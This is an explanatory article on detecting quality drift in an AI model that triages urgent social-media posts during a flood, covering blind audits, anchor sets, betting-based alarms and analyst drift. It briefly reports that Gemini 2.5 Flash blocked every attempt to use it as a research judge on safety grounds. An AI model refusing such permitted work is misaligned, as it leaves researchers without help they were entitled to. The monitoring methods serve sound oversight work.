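Suppose a flagged post takes three minutes to handle and a blind audit grade takes one. The 280 flagged posts then take 14 hours of work a day, and the 400 audits take nearly seven. When the flood worsens, the flagged posts take 18 hours, and the audit is the obvious thing to cut.

Cutting the sample completely during a flood would be a mistake, because the model's error rates are most likely to change then. But the desk doesn't have to read the sample the same day. Software can draw the 400 posts and save a file on each as it stands, and analysts can grade them after the water has gone down, which delays the estimate but keeps the sample random.

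Auditing posts just below the threshold also helps with the emergency itself, because analysts can find urgent posts that the model missed while there is still time to act on them. One in 48 of these posts is urgent, compared with one in 3.5 flagged posts and one in 1,800 elsewhere. At one post a minute, an analyst finds on average a little more than one urgent post an hour just below the threshold, and one every 30 hours elsewhere. During a surge, analysts should therefore clear the flagged posts first, then read the audit posts near the threshold, and leave the rest of the sample for later.

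The desk should also spread its audits across languages and types of threat. In Li's tests, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while a monitor that pooled all topics never did, even when a strong model checked 30% of items. A desk that checks 300 unflagged posts a day can't estimate sensitivity for each of ten languages, even over a fortnight. It could instead give most of the audits to a different language each week.

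### A sample daily report

This report uses the simpler design of auditing 100 flagged and 300 unflagged posts. It gives no sensitivity for the day because one missed post is too few to estimate it. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals for the number of posts, and they don't account for correlation between days.

| | Today | Last 14 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts received | 10,000 | 140,000 |
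| Posts flagged urgent | 280 | 3,920 |
| Flagged posts audited, and found urgent | 100, of which 29 | 1,400, of which 400 |
| Unflagged posts audited, and found urgent | 300, of which 1 | 4,200, of which 9 |
| Estimated urgent posts per day | 114 (75 to 260) | 101 (88 to 120) |
| Precision | 29% (22% to 36%) | 29% (27% to 30%) |
| Sensitivity | Too few finds | 79% (67% to 89%) |
| Different messages among the urgent posts found | 17 | 236 |
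| Unflagged posts the first analyst called urgent, and the second reader's check | 3, of which 1 confirmed | 21, of which 9 confirmed |
| Sampled posts still unread | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the model, prompt or policy | None | None |
| Missed post found today | Request for insulin from a street cut off by water, passed to the duty analyst at 2:15 pm | |

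## Why assessment quality changes over time

The desk's daily report records no change to the model, prompt or policy, and its 14-day estimates make sense only if little else changed. Quality can still drift, meaning the grades match the reference better or worse than before. The possible causes are changes in the model, the content, the analysts or the policy.

### A false rise in urgent posts

Suppose the model's specificity falls from about 98% to 97% and nothing else changes. The model then wrongly flags 297 of the 9,900 harmless posts instead of 200. If the desk still applies the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates, it estimates a prevalence of about 2.2%, or 224 urgent posts, when there are still 100. The table compares this day with two on which the flood really gets worse.

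| | Normal day | Specificity falls to 97% | Urgent posts double | Urgent posts double, sensitivity halves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly urgent posts | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Urgent posts flagged | 80 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| False alarms | 200 | 297 | 198 | 198 |
| All flags | 280 | 377 | 358 | 278 |
| Estimate with the old correction | 100 | 224 | 200 | 97 |

The false rise looks slightly bigger than the real doubling. In the last column, the model misses most of the new urgent posts because their wording is unfamiliar, so the dashboard shows a normal day.

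In a quiet week, a jump in the count from 100 to 224 would look strange, and somebody would probably read the posts to find the cause. During a flood, a manager expects a rise and is likely to take the same jump as confirmation and send help. But a flood also brings new kinds of post that can cause false alarms, such as news of rescues, warnings copied from other towns and jokes about boats. Expecting a rise is therefore a poor reason to trust the count.

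### When the model changes

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. Some change is random. Running the March version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey changed 2.8% of its answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of its answers changed.

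Their most useful finding for a triage desk is about formatting. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for a yes or no in square brackets, it followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, because it had started to capitalise the word. If a desk's software recognised only lower-case "urgent" and treated any other answer as unflagged, a similar update could empty the queue even if the model's judgements stayed the same.

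Those models are long out of date, but later ones have changed in similar ways. *SLM-Mod* (2024) compared the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o on comments from Reddit. Accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 65.8%, but sensitivity fell from 55.7% to 44.7%, and the August release missed 2,166 comments that the May release had caught. Precision rose a little. If about half of the test comments broke a rule, as these figures suggest, specificity rose from about 80% to 86%. In a stream where only 1% of posts break a rule, that update alone would cut flags by about 30%.

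OpenAI gave those two releases separate dates, so users could tell them apart, but that isn't always possible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's API (the interface through which other software uses a model). Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. A provider can point such a name at a newer version, so the model may have changed even if the desk reported "no changes".

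*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found undocumented changes in the topics that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models refused to discuss, although randomness could explain some of them. Refusals affect triage because a model that refuses to read a threat gives no grade. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge how heavily chatbots had filtered their answers, but it blocked every attempt on safety grounds. They also found signs that Gemini and ChatGPT filter more in the chat window than through the API. The size of the difference is uncertain because the judges in that study often disagreed with the human annotators. Even so, a desk should test its prompt through the interface it uses for the queue.

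A desk can also cause this kind of drift by editing the prompt or changing supplier. Meta, for example, is replacing Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark, for both moderation and user support, according to The Decoder. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) describes the switch as already made by 25 June. If Meta removes more threats this winter than last, the cause could be the new model, the move away from human review or a real increase in threats. Meta can separate the new model's effect from the others only if it ran Gemini and Muse Spark on the same posts.

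Users of the Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that has scored comments for toxicity since 2017, will have to switch to another tool. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* confirms that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that the company won't offer direct help with moving to another tool. After that date, nobody can score new posts with both Perspective and its replacement, so a moderation team that wants to connect its old figures to its new ones has to score the same posts with both tools before then. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, which will help, but those texts may be very different from the posts a particular team moderates.

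Updates to Perspective can distort trends in measured toxicity. Jigsaw retrained it without letting users stay on an older version. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old material with a newer version, and the toxicity ranking of well-known language models changed. In one widely used set of prompts, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49%. The newer version may well have been more accurate, but anyone who scored one year's comments with the old version and the next year's with the new one could have reported a large drop in toxicity that never happened.

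### When the content changes

*SLM-Mod* suggests that moderators consider open models, partly because moderators can choose not to update them. This prevents unexpected changes by the supplier, but a model that isn't updated can still get worse as language changes. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) explains that fixed word lists go out of date, missing new slurs and wrongly flagging words that have become harmless.

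*HALTT* (2026) cites studies in which hate speech classifiers did much worse on posts written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that their scores fluctuated from year to year. Over the whole period, most models got worse at detecting hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. That trade-off is bad for triage, and averaging the two scores could hide it completely. GPT-4o did best overall. Adding a newly coined word to a sentence also sometimes changed the models' answers.

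Slang usually changes over months, but an emergency can change what words mean in an afternoon. During a flood, "the bridge has gone" might be an urgent warning, while a week earlier it would probably have been about roadworks. People who want to evade moderation also change their spelling once they notice which words a platform removes. Assessment quality can change in these cases even though the model is the same, so a log of software updates would not explain the change.

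Retraining is sometimes the right response to changes in the content, even though it also changes the model. The sensible compromise is to keep each version fixed for a known period, then replace it on a recorded date.

### When the analysts change

Analysts can change their standard without noticing. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with 342 Harvard students. In the first, 21 students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at the start half came from the blue end. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The students who kept seeing an even mix didn't change their judgments.

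The effect was hard to prevent. It still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told students to stay consistent and offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent. Judging by their statistical model, the bonus weakened the effect by about 30%, while the instruction alone didn't weaken it.

Two of the later experiments are closer to triage. In one, 48 students started to see milder faces as threats when threatening faces became rare. In the other, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, and they rejected more of the ambiguous proposals as the share of unethical ones fell from a third to about 4%.

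An analyst could similarly start to call ordinary complaints urgent during a quiet month. In an emergency, the effect would probably reverse. When Levari and colleagues raised the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students called fewer of the borderline dots blue. Analysts surrounded by posts about people on roofs may start to grade the road post as only high, which would make the emergency look smaller than it is.

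Feedback can reverse the effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Without feedback, they counted more shades as blue as blue dots became rare. When they saw after each dot whether they were right, they counted fewer. The researchers explain this by suggesting that when targets are rare, most of the mistakes people hear about are false alarms, so they say yes less often. A supervisor who reports every false alarm to the analysts might therefore cause them to miss urgent posts more often.

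None of these experiments tested trained analysts with a written policy, and a good policy should reduce the effect. The experiments are still relevant to the desk, despite its prevalence of only 1% or 2%, because analysts spend most of their time on flagged posts. Of those posts, 29% are urgent on a normal day and 45% in the worse flood. This change is smaller than in the experiments but within the range they covered.

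Analysts also change their criteria because they learn something. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine software practitioners graded a language model's answers as good or bad. The model's task was to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. While grading, five practitioners wanted to add criteria for unexpected kinds of bad answer and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require this only of most entities. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and argue that nobody can fully define the criteria before seeing the answers.

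The study was small, each session lasted about an hour, and the participants had no fixed policy to learn. Still, a desk in the first days of a new kind of emergency is in a similar position. Its grades from the third day may be better than those from the first, but the two sets aren't comparable until somebody regrades the earlier posts.

A change in the analysts' standard can also change an unchanged model's measured performance. Suppose that in a quiet month they broaden their definition of "urgent" to include 20 more posts a day, five of which the model already flags. The model's measured sensitivity falls from 80% (80 of 100 posts) to 71% (85 of 120). The desk might then replace a model that is working as it did before.

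### When the policy changes

A desk can also change its definition of "urgent" on purpose, which makes some of its old labels wrong. Suppose that after the drowning it decides that any post sending people onto a recently closed road is urgent, even if the police may have reopened the road. Its test set has 1,000 posts, of which 100 were urgent under the old policy, and the new rule makes another 25 urgent. If the desk keeps the old labels, a model that applies the new policy perfectly will flag 125 posts and have a precision of only 80%, while a model that applies the old policy perfectly will get a perfect score.

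Changing "and" to "or" in a definition can change which comments count as toxic. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for the people who labelled Perspective's training data required only one of these conditions. A rude comment that wouldn't drive anyone away is toxic only under the "or" version. A desk that made such an edit would have to regrade every test post that meets only one of the conditions.

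Policy changes also make trends unreliable. For example, OpenAI's 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 wouldn't be comparable with a figure from before the company loosened its referral criteria. A rise could reflect an increase in dangerous users or just the lower threshold.

### When analysts and the model drift together

If only the model or only the analysts change, their agreement usually changes too, so the desk can notice. The desk loses this warning when both change in the same direction. This can happen if the analysts slowly widen "urgent" from 100 posts a day in January to 150 in June, even though the content stays the same, and the desk regularly retrains the model on their latest grades.

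| | January | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts the analysts call urgent | 100 | 150 |
| Posts the model flags | 280 | 420 |
| Flags the analysts agree with | 80 | 120 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 29% | 29% |
| Kappa | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The dashboard shows 50% more flags, and the usual statistics suggest that the model is performing as well as before. Specificity falls only from 98% to 97%, which is easy to overlook. But if analysts would have called only 80 of the 120 flagged posts they agreed with urgent in January, then the model's precision by January's standard has dropped to 19% (80 of 420 flags). Auditing more posts wouldn't reveal this drop, because the auditors' standard has changed too. To detect it, the desk needs grades that it recorded in January and has not changed since.

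Retraining can make a model's assessments change along with those of human reviewers. Meta trains its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions, so a gradual change in the reviewers' standard could carry over to the models. Changes in a model's grades can also influence analysts who see those grades before giving their own.

A third way is more speculative. When specificity falls to 97%, the share of flagged posts that are urgent drops from 29% to 21%. If analysts react as the students did, they will start to accept some of the extra false alarms as urgent. Measured precision would then fall by less than actual precision, and the analysts would appear to confirm the false rise in urgent posts.

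## How to detect drift and find its cause

How soon a desk can notice drift depends mostly on how many urgent posts its analysts have graded. To see that a model's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 60%, the desk needs about 80 adjudicated urgent posts from before the fall and another 80 from after it. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each period is roughly

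$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\,(0.16+0.24)}{0.04} \approx 78.$$

A fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 in each period.

A random sample would need 8,000 posts to include 80 urgent ones. With the desk's usual daily audit of 100 flagged and 300 unflagged posts, properly weighted, the same comparison takes about 17 days on each side of the change, and the flood will probably be over by then. A desk can get a warning sooner by adding up weak evidence from day to day, or by testing the model on posts that already have trusted grades.

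### Control charts

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to separate ordinary variation in a factory's output from variation with a specific cause. The chart plots one number per day around a centre line, with limits usually three standard deviations away. When analysts audit 100 flagged posts a day, they find about 29 urgent ones on average. The daily count has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the limits are roughly 15 and 42.

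Suppose the model's specificity falls from 98% to 97%, as in the false rise in urgent posts. The average count drops to 21, well inside the limits. A count of 15 or lower would occur on about 8% of days, so the chart would take 13 days on average to signal the change.

A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is faster for small lasting changes because it remembers earlier days. To watch for a drop from 29 to 21, the desk takes the halfway point, 25, and adds up how far each day's count $x_t$ falls below it:

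$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 25 - x_t).$$

The sum can't go below zero, so a run of good days doesn't hide a later problem. In this invented series, specificity falls on day 6 and the desk has set the alarm at 15.

| Day | Urgent posts among 100 flagged | 25 minus the count | Running sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | −7 | 0 |
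| 6 | 22 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 24 | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 17 | 8 | 18 (alarm) |

No single day falls outside the control chart's limits, but the running sum raises an alarm on the fourth day after the change. That is about the average delay for a drop of this size, and false alarms would occur less than once a year. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the monitoring of language models in terms of this long-standing trade-off between delay and false alarms.

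The chart doesn't show why the count fell. If the water goes down and only 50 posts are urgent, an unchanged model catches 40 of them and still raises about 200 false alarms, so precision drops to 17% and the running sum climbs faster than it did in the table.

### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

Many teams skip the charts and run an ordinary significance test whenever new data arrive. A 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the team runs it. If a desk tests each day's sample separately for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

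$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%.$$

Tests on overlapping data aren't independent, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, but it keeps growing as long as testing continues. Li measured this for what he calls the industry default, a rolling-window test repeated after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed. In streams that did change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

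A stricter daily threshold of 0.17% brings the chance of a false alarm over 30 days back to about 5%, but it makes the test much less sensitive, and the guarantee lasts only those 30 days. The desk instead needs a measure of evidence that it can check at any time, for as long as it likes.

### Anchors and bets

Li combines that kind of measure with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items whose human labels never change. He writes for companies that use one language model, the judge, to score another AI product. When the scores drop, a company doesn't know whether its product got worse or the judge changed. The desk has the same problem when its count jumps, because either the incoming content or the model may have changed.

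The desk would choose its anchors before monitoring starts, say 200 posts with adjudicated grades, and keep them out of the data it uses to tune the model. The current model then regrades one randomly chosen anchor after every few new posts. This takes no analyst time, because the human grades already exist. With severity written as a number from 0 (low) to 1 (urgent), each regrading gives a gap between the model's grade $y$ and the human grade $h$, which Li rescales to run from 0 to 1:

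$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}.$$

The baseline is $g_0$, the average gap when monitoring starts. It doesn't have to be one half, so a model that has always graded a little too high can keep doing so without causing an alarm.

The desk then makes an imaginary bet that the model's grades have risen. It starts with one unit of money, and each regrading multiplies what it has:

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\bigr).$$

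The desk has to fix the stake $\lambda_i$ before it sees the next gap. If the model hasn't changed, $g_i$ equals $g_0$ on average, so the bet is fair and the desk can't expect to profit from any strategy. If the grades have risen, the winnings compound. The money is therefore a running measure of the evidence for a change, which statisticians call an e-process.

Because the bet is fair, bettors on average leave with no more than they brought, so at most one in 40 can turn one unit into 40 and walk away. The chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 40 is therefore at most 2.5%, however often the desk looks. A second bet, that the grades have fallen, has the same limit, so the chance of a false alarm from either bet is at most 5%. In general, Li sets the threshold at $2R/\alpha$, where $R$ is the number of separate scores and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a false alarm. For one severity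 scale and a 5% chance, the threshold is 2 / 0.05 = 40.

Suppose an update raises the gap by a steady 0.05 and the stake is 1. Each regrading multiplies the money by 1.05, and

$$1.05^{75} \approx 38.8, \qquad 1.05^{76} \approx 40.8,$$

so the alarm comes after 76 regradings. On a four-level scale, a change of this size could mean that the model now grades three anchors in ten one level higher. The winnings would then come in jumps, and the alarm would take about 80 regradings. Real gaps also vary for other reasons, which slows it down further. If the desk regrades 200 anchors a day, it would still probably hear about the update within a day, compared with 17 days for the audit.

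Doubling the stake to 2 would cut the wait to 39 regradings. But with a baseline of 0.5, a single urgent anchor that the model graded low would wipe out all the money, leaving none for later bets. Li's method sets each stake from the earlier gaps, so it bets little until a pattern appears.

A limit on the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is stricter than a permanent desk needs. It also has a cost, because money lost over a quiet year has to be won back before the alarm can go off. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a version that adds a fresh unit of money at every step:

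$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the latest return. It guarantees an average time between false alarms. A threshold of 20,000 means at least 20,000 regradings on average, or 100 days at 200 a day. With the same steady gain of 0.05, a bet in one direction would get there after 141 regradings, no matter how long nothing had happened before.

### Deciding what changed

An anchor alarm can only come from the model, its prompt or the software around it, because new posts never enter the anchor set. The desk's main alarm, on the number of urgent posts, can come from either the model or the posts. Li combines the two alarms in a simple rule with a waiting period, the guard window:

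- If the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, or within the guard window after it, the model changed.
- If the main alarm goes off and the anchors stay quiet for the whole window, the posts changed.
- If neither goes off, there is no verdict.

The wait is necessary because a changed model also distorts the main count, so the main alarm may go off first. In one test with a large simulated change, Li used only 50 anchors and regraded one after every 20 items. The main alarm usually went off first, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and one regraded after every five items, the rule never made this error.

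He tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers with human ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, and again on 1,498 summaries. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items. After the first 300, he either replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, or kept Gemini 3.1 Pro and told it to score more strictly.

| Test | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model version, detected as a judge change | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
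| Stricter prompt, judge correctly blamed | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change, false alarms from the anchor bet | 3% | 3% |
| No change, false alarms from the rolling test | 75% | 67% |
| New model version, detected by a relative of the cumulative-sum chart | 8% | 40% |

The rule never attributed the new model version's effect to the product, but this is weak evidence that the rule works. The new version scored more generously, and Li's main alarm reacts only to falling scores, so it had little chance to go off. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers scores. The abstract gives 240 of 240 for that prompt on summaries, but the detailed results list 120 runs.

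The results are promising for an inexpensive method, but they come from one preprint and don't involve harmful content. Each of Li's streams also contained only one change, always at the same point. The method has two further weaknesses that matter more for triage than for chatbot answers.

In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict for those too. He reasons that a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy. A company can fix its judge first and look at the product later, but if the flood gets worse on the day a supplier updates the model, the same verdict would lead the desk to dismiss a real rise in urgent posts.

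The average gap can also stay small when many grades change. When Li changed the model version, the average score for correctness moved by only 0.008, but the two versions scored 30% of the answers differently. A triage model could similarly grade some urgent posts as high and an equal number of high posts as urgent, and the average wouldn't move. The desk should therefore run separate bets on missed urgent anchors and on false alarms. Urgent posts are too rare in its normal stream, so it also needs a set with a larger share of them. Half urgent and half borderline would be a reasonable mix.

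### What anchors can't detect

An anchor set tests the model on old posts, so it can't show how the model handles new ones. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that lose accuracy even though nobody has changed the model. It used 600 German and English conversations from online shopping, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Each judge scored a stream of 500 conversation turns while software periodically rewrote its prompt so that its scores would match the human ratings. After item 214, the mix of ratings changed abruptly.

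In the worst affected of 12 set-ups, the rewritten prompts had an average error of 0.37 points just before the change, 58% lower than the original prompt's. Just after it, their error was 0.66, 12% higher than the original prompt's. In nine of the 12 set-ups, the rewritten prompts still did better than the original, but always by a smaller margin than before. The judge and its prompt were the same before and after the change, so a set of old anchors would have received the same grades and not revealed the problem. Fitting the prompt closely to earlier items may have made it worse on later ones, although Kleinkop and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

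Further rewriting helped, and by the end of the stream all 12 set-ups were better than the original prompt, though 10 of them had a smaller advantage than before the change. Rewriting the prompt when error over the last 20 items was high gave an overall error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on a fixed schedule. The 0.47 result depends on having an accurate human rating for every item immediately, which no desk has during a flood.

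The remedy for new content is a blind audit of fresh posts, both flagged and unflagged. Software can help decide where to look. Zhou and colleagues use a language model to suggest how the stream has changed, for example that more posts mention a dam, and then bet on whether the next posts fit the suggestion. This way, nobody has to decide in advance what to watch for. But a flood always changes what people write about, so such an alarm is almost certain and doesn't mean the grades are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) makes the same point about earlier methods that look for any statistical change. The desk should treat an alarm about the dam as a reason to audit more posts that mention it.

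Anchors also don't detect drift among the analysts, because the comparison doesn't use their current grades. The blind audit does use those grades, so a drop in agreement there could come from the model or the analysts.

### Giving analysts old cases again

Repeating posts after a few weeks, without telling analysts, shows how often they contradict themselves. Doing the same with posts from months earlier can show whether their standard has changed. Random errors should raise and lower grades about equally often, while a change in the standard moves most of the changed grades in one direction. Suppose analysts regrade 100 old posts over two weeks and give 12 a different grade, 10 of them higher and two lower. If random errors were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

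Most of these posts should be borderline. If analysts widen "urgent" from 100 posts a day to 150, only 50 of the 9,900 other posts change grade, so a random sample of 100 old posts would contain, on average, about 0.5 posts whose grade changed. The desk should choose posts on which a panel originally split, rather than posts that one analyst once graded urgent. Some of those urgent grades were mistakes, and because urgent is the top grade, correcting them can only lower the grade, which would look like a stricter standard. Famous cases, such as the post behind a drowning, are useless because everyone remembers the answer.

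Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a similar practice at Meta, where language models and human reviewers judge whether customer-service chatbots did their job. Reviewers get unannounced test cases in their normal queue, and fortnightly tests led to more than 70 reassignments. When accuracy drops, the team investigates both the reviewers and the model. After such investigations, the process found 80% of failures on one product, up from 58%, and 81% of the gaps in a business's information on another, up from 24%. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, since teams investigate when the numbers are unusually bad.

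The paper also shows how long a poor judge can go unnoticed. A panel of model judges had been in use for over a year, and each component's scores looked acceptable. When auditors first checked the whole system on live conversations, its Youden's J for detecting failures of the chatbot's own ability was −0.022, no better than guessing. J later reached 0.55.

Over four and a half months of continuous checks, the model and the reviewers both improved when measured against the same auditors. This could be real improvement, or the model, reviewers and auditors could all have been converging on the same habits, because they used the same guidelines and learned from the same disputed cases. Later, the reviewers' labels matched the auditors' completely. Luo and Gao sensibly call the reviewers' accuracy after that point unmeasurable rather than perfect. Cases graded before the project could help distinguish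 improvement from convergence, as long as nobody has used them for training.

### Renewing the reference set

Any fixed set goes out of date as language and policy change. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* how Netflix keeps its set current. Its judge checks short texts that tell viewers why they might like a show. During a test with tens of millions of members, people rated about 300 new texts a week, with extra weight on newly added titles. The sample included texts that the judge had passed, sent back for revision or rejected. At least three people rated each text, and Netflix added the results to its set, which had started with about 900.

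Netflix requires the judge's agreement with the majority label to be no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This is fair in a week of difficult texts, because the raters disagree more too, but it also lowers the pass mark when a rater gets careless. If three raters match the majority on 90%, 92% and 94% of texts, the judge needs 88%. If the first rater slips to 80%, the judge needs only about 74%. A desk that copied this rule should also use hidden repeat cases to tell whether the posts had become harder or the rater worse.

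If the judge fails, software proposes new criteria, which a person must approve, and Netflix keeps the old version in case the new one is worse. The judge passed every week of the five-week test, so this part of the system has never run on a live service. The weekly reading still turned up problems that the scores didn't show, such as comparisons between two stand-up specials that share the same tags but come from very different cultures. The experts revised the guidelines when such patterns recurred.

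If the desk simply swaps one set of anchors for another, it may not be able to compare new results with those from earlier months. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% on the old anchors in May and 70% on their replacements in June. The model could have drifted, or the new posts could be harder. If the desk runs both sets on the same day and gets 80% and 70%, the new posts are harder. It can then retire the old set and compare later results with 70%.

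Fresh labels also reflect any change in the analysts' standard, so the desk should check the hidden repeats before it creates new anchors. Luo and Gao keep a fixed set for testing new versions of the judge alongside the sets they renew, which seems right. Neither kind of set should include posts that the desk has used to improve the prompt, because the labels on those posts have already shaped it. After a deliberate change of policy, the desk has to regrade the affected anchors, measure a new baseline and restart the bets.

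### Reading the alarms during a flood

During an emergency, the most pressing question is usually whether a jump in flags reflects a real rise in urgent posts. Grading 50 flagged posts blind takes less than an hour and can often answer this. If the number of urgent posts has doubled and the model is unchanged, about 22 of the 50 will be urgent. If only specificity has changed, falling to 97%, about 11 will be. Treating 17 or more as a real rise gives the wrong answer at most about one time in 20 in either case. If both changes have happened, about 18 will be urgent on average, so a count near 17 is a reason to act as if the rise is real.

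Drift is harder to spot when urgent posts double and the model's sensitivity halves, because the flag count and precision both look normal even though the model misses 120 urgent posts. An audit of 300 unflagged posts would find three or more missed urgent posts on about 70% of such days, compared with 2% or 3% of normal days. The audit takes five hours of reading, but until the desk does it, it can't rule out that the model is missing most of the urgent posts.

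The table is for a desk that runs all four checks: the flag count, the anchors, the blind audit of fresh posts, and the old cases it gives back to analysts.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do | During an emergency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags rise, and the other checks stay normal | More urgent posts | Trust the count after the usual correction | Send help |
| The anchor alarm goes off, and analysts grade old cases as before | A new model version, prompt or software fault | Return to the previous version, or measure the new error rates and reset the baseline | Grade 50 flagged posts before dismissing a rise, and take the count from the audit until the model is fixed |
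| The audit finds more errors, but anchors and old cases stay normal | A new kind of content | Add examples to the prompt, and test it on the anchors before using it | Search for the new wording by hand and send the matches to analysts |
| Analysts' grades on old cases shift, but the anchors stay normal | A change in the analysts' standard | Discuss the cases that changed, then retrain the analysts or put the new standard in the policy | Keep grading, save each post's file, and regrade borderline posts afterwards |
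| The anchor alarm goes off and old cases shift the same way, but the audit stays normal | The model has learned the analysts' new standard | Stop retraining, choose one standard, and regrade the anchors by it | Don't compare today's count with earlier months |
| The anchor alarm goes off just after a policy change | Out-of-date anchor labels | Regrade the affected anchors and restart the bets | Rely on the blind audit until then |
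| No alarm | No change, or one too small to detect | Report the smallest change that the checks would have caught | Keep reading some unflagged posts |
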